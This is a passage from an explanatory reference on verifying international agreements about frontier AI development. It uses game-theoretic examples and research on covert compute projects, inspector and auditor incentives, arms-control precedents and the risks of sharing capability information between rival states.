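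In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the scenario's team writes that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading developers had before the deal. The team estimates around a 10% chance that the project would stay undetected and surpass top human experts before 2040.

A covert project's chance of failure can be higher than the monitor's chance of finding it. For example, a project might have a 40% chance of staying hidden and, if it did, a 25% chance of advancing fast enough. Its chance of success would then be 10%, but q, the monitor's chance of finding it, would be only 60%. Slow progress would account for the other 30 percentage points of the 90% chance of failure, and the estimate would change if efficient algorithms leaked to the project.

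The authors had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they remain substantially uncertain. They conclude that a covert project wouldn't be worth attempting because it would probably fail, but a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might sign and cheat simply because the agreement would slow the United States.

How much a hidden project matters also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one author argues that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, where declared computing keeps growing. The same number of hidden chips might matter a great deal if the world had dismantled its chip industry instead.

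### Research that needs little computing

Limits on computing don't stop people from inventing more efficient algorithms, so some proposals would restrict research as well. Developers needed less than eight H100-equivalents of computing hardware for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, according to a study Scher cites. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

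But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. Testing an idea at larger scale takes more chips, which makes the researcher easier to detect. The monitor can also review training at declared data centres for undisclosed methods. If a covert team developed a new algorithm on a few chips and then tried to use it on a large declared cluster, the review could expose it.

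Scher lists 28 measures for verifying research restrictions or increasing confidence in them, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising for finding covert projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A monitor could also focus on the people with the necessary skills, who probably number in the tens of thousands. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

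These methods would become less useful as AI systems took over the research. A covert project would then need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer researchers to interview. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because capable AI systems could use them to develop and test new ideas. An agreement would be easier to verify if it began before AI could do most of the research.

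### What finding nothing shows

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a covert programme. It carries out a search that would find such a programme 70% of the time, and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a programme exists is now

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

A search that would succeed 90% of the time would lower it to 2.4%. A government that started out more suspicious would arrive at a higher figure from the same result.

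| Chance of a covert programme before the search | After a 30% search finds nothing | After a 70% search finds nothing | After a 90% search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15% | 7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 55% | 29% |

In the trust dilemma with C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, a government without further verification complies if it puts the chance of cheating at one third or less. Suppose a search with a 70% chance of detecting cheating finds none. A government that initially put the chance of cheating at 50% would then comply, but one that started at 80% would not, even if both agreed on the quality of the search and the evidence it produced. To comply, the more suspicious government would need a search that finds nothing despite having at least an 87.5% chance of detecting cheating.

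Governments may also disagree about how likely a search is to find a covert project. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thinks espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. Someone who estimated 30% would learn much less from a search that found nothing. Suppose a government thought there was a 20% chance that a covert project existed, and that the search was equally likely to have a 30% or a 90% chance of finding it. Finding nothing would lower the government's estimate to 9%. Repeating the search and again finding nothing would lower it only to 6%, because a second failure would also make it more likely that the search was poor.

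A good search also deters cheating, so it might lower the initial suspicion, but only if the rival knows how good the search is. An intelligence agency that keeps its methods secret may find more violations but deter fewer.

How much a government learns from a search that finds nothing also depends on the size of the suspected programme. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance of a programme with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a 10% chance of one with 1,000, and its search would find the large one 90% of the time and the small one 10% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a large programme falls to about 1%, while the chance of a small one stays at about 10%. That would be very reassuring if the agreement limits only the largest training runs, but a government trying to verify a ban on research would learn almost nothing.

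## Developers and monitors with interests of their own

In most of the games described so far, each country is a single player and the monitor is just a probability of detecting violations. Real agreements involve more people who make their own choices. A company can break the rules without telling its government, a government can avoid finding out, and inspectors can write what the people paying them want to read.

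### Joining and complying are separate decisions

A developer can join an agreement and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. A fine for violations makes cheating less attractive, but it also discourages honest membership if the monitor sometimes fines innocent members.

Let V be what membership is worth to a developer after it has paid the cost of complying, compared with staying outside, and let G be what it would gain on top of that by secretly cheating. As before, q is the chance that the monitor catches a violation and α the chance that it wrongly accuses a compliant member. If F is the fine, a member prefers complying to cheating when

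(q − α)F > G,

and it prefers honest membership to staying outside when

αF < V.

Suppose that a developer gains 10 by cheating and 1 from membership, and that the monitor catches half of all violations and wrongly fines 5% of compliant members. Members then comply only if the fine is above about 22, but an honest developer joins only if it is below 20, so no fine achieves both. A fine of 21 would be especially bad because only dishonest developers would join. They would expect to gain 0.5 by cheating, while an honest developer would expect to lose slightly. If the monitor catches 70% of violations instead, any fine between about 15 and 20 works.

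A workable fine exists whenever q/α is greater than 1 + G/V. In the example, q/α is 10 but must exceed 11. Negotiators could therefore make a fine workable without catching more cheats. Cutting wrongful fines from 5% to 4% would allow a fine between about 22 and 25, and raising the value of membership from 1 to 1.2 would allow one between about 22 and 24.

The value of membership also depends on who else has joined, since a developer gains little by slowing down if its main rivals don't. Suppose membership is worth 3 when the agreement covers all frontier AI capacity and proportionally less when it covers a smaller share, and that complying costs 1. With a fine of 16, a compliant member also loses 0.8 on average to wrongful fines. Joining is then worthwhile only if the agreement covers more than 60% of capacity. An agreement that began with a few small developers could fail even though every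 developer would gain from one that covered all capacity.

A government can order its own companies to join, but they may try to stop it from signing. In the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts.

### Cheating a government and cheating with its help

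A developer that violates an agreement may be deceiving its home government or working with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that governments need to verify compliance by domestic as well as foreign actors.

Suppose the home government's regulator would catch a violation 50% of the time and the international monitor, working independently, would catch it 40% of the time. A developer that hides a violation from both has a 70% chance of being caught, so with the earlier figures and a fine of 16, it complies. If the government helps the developer hide the violation, only the international monitor can catch it, and deterrence would take a fine of almost 29, well above what an honest member would accept. Even 40% may be too high, because the government could warn the developer before an inspection or delay the inspectors at the border. The government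 could also refund the fine, in which case no fine on the company would deter violations and the penalty would have to fall on the state.

If the developer is acting alone, punishing its home state could end an agreement that both governments want to keep. The international monitor could do more good by giving its evidence to the developer's home government.

A rival government that discovers a violation can ask for access to the site to help judge whether the home government helped or knew nothing. Suppose the rival starts by thinking the two equally likely, and that a government that knew nothing would grant access 90% of the time, while one that had helped would grant it 30% of the time. The chance that the home government helped then falls to 25% if it grants access and rises to 88% if it refuses. The test would become less informative once governments expected it, since a guilty one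 could empty the site first and blame the company.

In a middle case, a government benefits from its developer's lead and deliberately avoids learning how the developer got it. An agreement could discourage this by holding states responsible for their companies' violations, whether or not they knew about them. That would give governments a reason to investigate, but it would also penalise some that had investigated thoroughly and been deceived. This would make states less willing to join, just as a higher rate of wrongful fines would.

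### Why a regulator would bother to enforce

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) treat the regulator as a player with its own payoffs. Their model has three populations. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. The model is evolutionary, meaning that players copy peers who are doing better, so successful behaviour spreads without anyone having to calculate the best strategy.

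In the basic version, a regulator receives funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not it has done its job. Enforcing the rules costs money, and punishing an unsafe developer costs more. A regulator that does nothing is therefore always better off than one that enforces, so enforcement disappears however severe the punishment for developers. Developers then stop paying for safety. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it is better for them than no AI, but if it harms them, they don't adopt it and nobody gains.

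Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. The first is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Let x be the share of users who trust AI, y the share of developers who comply, k the cost of enforcement, and r the reward for a catch minus the cost of punishing. Enforcement pays when

x(1 − y)r > k.

In one set of simulations, k is 0.5 and r is 1.5. If all users trust AI, regulators gain by enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers gain by complying only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Some of these simulations cycle endlessly between enforcement and idleness, for the same reason as in the inspection game.

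The second remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and refuse AI that a bad regulator has overseen. An idle regulator then loses its funding, b, and enforcement pays when

bx + x(1 − y)r > k.

If all users pay attention, and enforcement brings the regulator a benefit (b) of 4 at a cost (k) of 0.5, the regulator gains 3.5 by enforcing even when every developer complies, which breaks the cycle. But if enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by continuing once developers comply. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible, because evaluating frontier models takes a lot of computing and the same scarce experts that developers want to hire. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different model. Regulators tend to stop acting as their costs rise, but they do more if inaction damages their reputation.

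### Trust as checking less often

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes the penalty that a regulator imposes but does not model the regulator as a player. It focuses on users, who deal with the same developer many times and can pay to check whether its product is safe. In this model, trusting a developer means checking it less often, whereas elsewhere in this reference trust is a probability. For example, a trusting user might check every time until the developer has been safe three times in a row, and after that only a quarter of the time.

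With their figures, too much trust makes cheating profitable. A developer earns 4 from each use of its product, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1. Over ten rounds, a safe developer earns an average of 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but 0.39 from a user who checks and leaves after the first bad round. If all users are one of these two types, cheating earns more than safety once about 89% of them never check. If the penalty is 1, cheating earns less than safety even when nobody checks.

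When checking costs users little, developers in these simulations become fully safe even with the low penalty. At a moderate cost, safety rises and falls in cycles. At a high cost, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and adoption collapses. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires a penalty greater than the cost of safety, and checks that cost little enough for users to make them at least occasionally.

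### From a national regulator to an international monitor

Both papers model regulation within a country or a bloc such as the European Union. Applying them to a treaty requires replacing users with member governments. A government "trusts" the monitor when it restrains its own developers based on the monitor's reports, and it checks the monitor with its own intelligence services.

Some of the logic also applies to governments. A government that keeps checking gives the other side a reason to comply and the monitor a reason to do its job. But walking away after the first bad round protects a user only because one bad round does limited harm. If a single undetected breakout could be decisive, a government can't rely on walking away afterward.

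The remedy of judging monitors by their record would also be harder to apply to an AI agreement. A monitor that finds no cheating may have deterred it all or may never have looked. Alalawi and colleagues simulate a hundred regulators, so a bad one stands out and the others can copy better ones. An AI agreement would probably have a single monitor, with no others for comparison. Alalawi and colleagues also leave out competition between regulatory blocs, which they call essential for later work and which would dominate a US–China agreement.

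The most serious difference is that a treaty member might cut an international monitor's budget to punish it for honest enforcement, whereas users can't do this to a national regulator. Suppose two governments each pay half of a monitor's budget of 4, and the monitor finds that one of them has cheated. If it reports this, the accused government stops paying and the monitor keeps 2. If it stays silent, it keeps 4, or 2 if the other government learns of the cover-up and stops paying. Silence is therefore at least as good for the monitor's budget as reporting, even if the cover-up is certain to come out.

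If ten members pay equal shares, an honest report costs the monitor 0.4, while an exposed cover-up could cost it the other nine shares, or 3.6. The monitor therefore does better to report if the chance of exposure is more than one in nine. In practice, the United States and China would probably pay far more than anyone else, which would bring back the two-member problem. They could avoid it by paying several years in advance, so that neither could cut the budget after an unwelcome finding.

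### Paying auditors to find nothing

Governments could also hire private auditors, whose terms of payment would then matter a great deal. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models auditors that choose whether to invest in good methods. Investing costs an auditor 1 unit and raises the share of unsafe companies it catches from zero to 60%. Companies see whether their auditor has invested before they decide how to behave.

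The obvious scheme is to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Bova and colleagues compare it with "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2, their formulas give auditors the following payoffs.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
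|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it shows the case where good auditing changes what companies do. Under the bounty, a careful auditor deters its companies from unsafe behavior, so it has nobody to catch and loses its investment. Under the vigilant scheme, a careful auditor earns 0.2 and a careless one earns nothing. The vigilant scheme doesn't reward care if companies would be safe anyway, which saves money, or if they would be unsafe whatever the auditor did, which is more worrying.

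The government can take the money back only if it learns about missed violations. If it learns about each one with probability d, the payment has to be greater than 1/d for care to be worthwhile. That means more than 2 if the government learns about half of missed violations, and more than 10 if it learns about a tenth. For secret AI programmes, d could be very low. The journal version of the paper, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), adds that the benefits weaken when there are about ten AI companies instead of fifty, and an AI agreement might cover fewer than ten.

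Penalties can also arrive too late. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if they disliked the rating. An agency that refused to give the rating a bank wanted would have lost business at once, while the consequences of careless ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten its survival.

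### A field test with polluting factories

The best evidence on monitors with interests of their own comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting plants to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Dishonest auditors could lose their licence. Even so, plants could buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared auditors' readings with independent ones and found that 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below it.

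Duflo and colleagues then worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. False passes fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful under the new one, where their incentives were different.

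The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. It also depended on a regulator that wanted the truth and a second agency that could repeat the measurements, and an AI agreement would have to create both. A factory's pollution can be measured again two weeks later, but a developer could delete a model in that time, so a second team could repeat an audit only if the first had preserved the evidence.

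American rules for AI are closer to Gujarat's old system. Developers choose their own auditors under the White House accord, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* finds the same flaw in recent legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verification organisations, which the developers would typically select and pay. The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money. Insurance might suit domestic safety, but a payout would do little for a rival state that had lost a strategic race.

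California passed laws in September that set standards for organisations that evaluate AI models and create a register of them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the legislators involved, has warned that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest. WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between those companies and outside evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on.

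Domestic audits could eventually support a treaty. AVERI, an institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, has helped develop a scale of four assurance levels. The lowest roughly matches current practice, and the highest, "treaty-grade", is strong enough for states to base an agreement on, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A foreign government would have little reason to accept an audit as treaty-grade if the developer could dismiss the auditor.

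### Who has done the inspecting

Past arms control agreements give some idea of which inspectors states have been willing to admit. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted 99 compliance mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015 by who carried out the inspections.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
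| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body created by the treaty or an existing outside body | 5% | 47% |

Chennery and colleagues found that the two parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. They also found that institutions ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms but carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation.

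The figures show what states agreed to, but not which arrangement worked better. Many of the mechanisms come from the same treaty, so they aren't 99 independent cases. Still, the figures suggest that a purely US–China agreement with a neutral inspectorate would be unusual.

Mutual inspection could be very intensive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes these inspections and also examines the same data. All ten clauses that forbid interference with another state's satellites and other national means of observation are in bilateral agreements. Institutions use remote monitoring, such as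 cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the best-known neutral inspectorate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits it with uncovering undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran in the early 2000s and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, notes that member states supplied intelligence in both cases. The agency's ability to detect violations therefore depended partly on governments that had a stake in the result.

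The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) protects itself against biased sources by comparing them, which makes a state's false declaration easier to detect. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 of the agency's tools, which draw on what states declare, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news reports and tips from other states.

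Krawec also assesses how easily each tool could be adapted to AI. A database of public information about models and chips rates highly, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers receive a middling rating. A compulsory inventory of every data centre's hardware rates low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it. So the tools that would be easiest to adopt would reveal the least about a developer with something to hide.

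Events in Iran have since shown how much even experienced inspectors depend on the state they inspect. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors left in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by November 2026 they had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and it did not know what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda when the agency's head addressed the council.

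The agency stated publicly what it could not verify, which a neutral monitor can do. Any further action was up to governments. An inspectorate for frontier AI would be in a weaker position because the most important sites would be in the United States and China, which can both veto Security Council resolutions.

### Neutral inspectors or the rival's own

One argument for mutual inspection is that American and Chinese inspectors would badly want to find any secret AI programme in the other's country, so neither side would need a bounty or a clawback. Each country also has engineers who understand frontier AI, whom a neutral body might struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who hope to work for a developer later also have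 a reason to be lenient with it.

Mutual inspection could also start sooner than inspection by an international agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the IAEA didn't settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after it was founded. That delay would be too long for an AI agreement whose response window may last a year.

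The main weakness of a rival's inspectors is that other people have good reason to doubt them. In an invented example, a rival's inspectors catch 80% of violations but also accuse 20% of compliant sites, out of suspicion or for political advantage. Neutral inspectors catch 60% of violations and accuse 5% of compliant sites. If one site in ten is in violation, 31% of the rival's accusations are correct, compared with 57% of the neutral inspectors' accusations.

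How much this matters depends on who has to respond to cheating. A rival that responds by resuming its own development needs to convince nobody else, but if the response is sanctions by many countries, the evidence has to persuade governments with no stake in the quarrel. This may be part of why states inspect each other under bilateral agreements and rely on institutions under multilateral ones. Coordination matters too, since two parties can arrange mutual visits far more easily than a hundred can.

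False accusations also affect who will join. In the example from the beginning of this section, cheating gains 10 and membership is worth 1. With the neutral inspectors, a fine between 18 and 20 deters cheating and keeps membership worthwhile. With the rival's more vigilant inspectors, no fine does both, because compliance needs a fine above 17 and joining needs one below 5. The limit for joining is lower because these inspectors make many more false accusations.

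Neutral inspectors, by contrast, are too reluctant to accuse. No member state has used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests that governments can be reluctant too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think such powers go unused when a great power backs the violator, and a frontier developer's home government would usually be a great power. They propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would work only if the trigger rarely gave false alarms, since somebody would otherwise have to make the political decision of which alarms to ignore.

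The two approaches can be combined. Under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, a joint technical body carries out inspections and shares its information with separate American and Chinese verification efforts, which also use their own intelligence. This would make it hard for the joint body to hide a violation that both governments could see in the data, or for a government to invent one. The national teams would serve the same purpose as the agency that repeated the readings in Gujarat. The drawback is that each rival would learn a great deal about the other's AI programme.

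Rivals have built verification tools together before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment to test seismic methods for monitoring a limit on nuclear tests (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025). Daley proposes similar joint tests of AI monitoring systems.

A combined system still depends on at least one of the two governments wanting the truth to come out. If each had a violation to hide, they could agree to overlook both, and the other members would find out only if the joint body could publish its findings without either government's permission.

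## Information sharing that reassures and information sharing that endangers

Inspectors who check whether a developer is keeping an agreement also learn other things about the developer, such as how capable its models are and how it trains them. This harms nobody when the parties cooperate, but when they distrust each other, a rival may use what it learns to plan an attack, copy a method or decide that it can win a race after all.

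Developers and governments could share four kinds of information, and each can help or harm in its own way.

| Information | Example | How it can reassure | How it can endanger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance evidence | Proof that no training run exceeded the limit | The rival has less reason to suspect cheating | Inspectors may learn where a data centre is vulnerable |
| Capability levels | Test scores of an unreleased model | A rival that wrongly feared it was behind may slow down | Rivals that discover they are close may cut safety to win |
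| Safety findings | A report that a training method makes models deceptive | Other developers can avoid the same accident | Details of a dangerous ability may help someone use it |
| Algorithms | A more efficient way to train models | Outsiders can examine how a developer built its model | A covert programme can copy it |

Safety findings look the easiest to share. *Verification for International AI Governance* classifies agreements to share knowledge of AI risks as verifiable today, but only if the sending state can tolerate the danger of misuse. Better technology wouldn't reduce that danger much, because a government can't make its rival forget what it has learned. The receiving state also has to judge whether the information is authentic and complete. A rival could, for example, falsely report that a promising training method is dangerous, hoping that others will abandon it.

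### When rivals know how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that a race can become more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities, although one might expect this knowledge to calm them.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. (This small s is unrelated to the payoff S.) Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

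Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

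With Δ = 0.2 and hostility e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If hostility falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. The leader would like to be safer still, but the follower would then cut its own safety to win. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could expect 0.25 from losing and almost 0.3 from winning with a safety just under 0.3, so the risk would be about 70%.

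Armstrong and colleagues compare this with races in which teams know less. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a larger μ means skill matters more and cutting corners less. For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Hostility (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
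| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest because a team that doesn't know its own progress or its rivals' can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this state, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 know far more about their own progress, so comparing the last two columns is more useful.

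A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. A weak team usually loses to a stronger and safer one, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, the danger comes from teams with similar capabilities, whether weak or strong. With μ at 2, there is a 1% chance that both capabilities are below 0.2, but a 19% chance that they are within 0.2 of each other. Knowing both capabilities can still be safer, as in the third row of the table, because a team that sees it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

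More competitors make a race with full information more dangerous, because one of them is more likely to be just behind the leader. When e and μ are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%.

The model also gives a reason to share safety techniques, because making safety easier to achieve reduces risk even between rivals who still want to beat each other. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a larger μ can also mean that safety is easier to achieve relative to building the AI. If a shared technique doubled μ from 1 to 2, the risk between two fully hostile and fully informed teams would fall from 67% to 42%.

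Sharing the prize also reduces the risk. Bova, Müller and Harack study a pledge by developers to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half to causes that the loser values as much as its own success, losing is only half as bad. This has the same effect as lowering e from 1 to 0.5, and with Δ = 0.2 the risk falls from 80% to 60%. In their model, firms rarely want to withdraw from the pledge after learning each other's capabilities. Making the winner pay is harder, since a company with such a powerful AI might be able to obstruct a court.

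### How much a small lead matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55% if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

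A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness (m) also affects whether states should know each other's capabilities. In the main simulation, where hostility is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, this knowledge makes the race safer if m is below 6 and more dangerous if m is above 6. When m is low, two states that know they are close in capability gain little by cutting safety, so they cut it very little. States that know only their own capability respond less to a fall in m, and a weak one may still risk cutting safety because it fears it is far behind.

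Secrecy is safer at high m, but a slightly different μ or e could reverse this. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49% with these settings whether or not states know each other's capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with past races. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Credible disclosure might have prevented some of that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States learned that it was slightly behind, hurried its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built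 nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals didn't start a race because they didn't know how far along it was.

These are single examples with many other possible explanations, so they show how the mechanism might work, not how often it does. Decisiveness is also hard to measure, and Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how certain people were about progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and spending and secrecy grew. If AI follows this pattern, disclosing capabilities would help early in a race and become riskier near the end. A government that believes exaggerated claims about imminent superintelligence might also start cutting corners too soon.

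Neither of these models includes an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when agreements are possible, each state can also use information to make its restraint depend on what the other does. This is how timely detection supports restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing capability levels is therefore most dangerous if the agreement breaks down, because both sides then know how close they are and can't unlearn it.

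Negotiators might reduce this danger by asking for evidence of compliance that doesn't include test scores. This would work for a limit on the computing used in training, but not for a limit on capability itself, because the monitor would then need to know what the models can do.

### Why inspection can cost more than it is worth

Arms control agreements are rare, even though arms races are expensive and two rivals should usually be able to find an agreement that leaves both better off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspection has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

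In one model, one state may arm and another monitors it. The monitoring state always has some chance of detecting a violation through spies and satellites. If the monitored state admits inspectors, this chance rises, but the monitoring state may also do better in a war or an arms race. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep the monitored state safe.

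The two limits can conflict, as a simplified example shows. In the prisoner's dilemma with C = 3, T = 4 and R = 2, the share of violations the monitor detects in time, q, must be at least 50%. If inspections also expose weaknesses, the inspecting side would get 2 + vq from a race instead of 2, where v is the military value of the secrets. The inspecting side keeps the agreement only while 2 + vq is no more than 3, so q can be at most 1/v. If v is 1.5, any q between 50% and 67% works. If v is 3, q can't safely exceed 33%, which is below the 50% minimum, so no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

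Coe and Vaynman find that the two states could always reach an agreement if inspections exposed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could allow enough access that inspectors would almost certainly discover cheating. This assumes that inspection costs very little compared with an arms race. In Gan's game, by contrast, inspections expose nothing and their cost ends the agreement.

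Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They didn't limit armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would see how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

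Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because inspections threatened Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and the inspectors wanted to enter his palaces. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

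The case matters for any inspector who treats a refusal as evidence. In the earlier example of a rival asking for access to a site, the chance that the home government had helped its developer cheat rose from 50% to 88% after a refusal. If the visit would also expose military secrets, an innocent government might refuse 60% of the time instead of 10%, and a refusal would raise that chance only to 54%.

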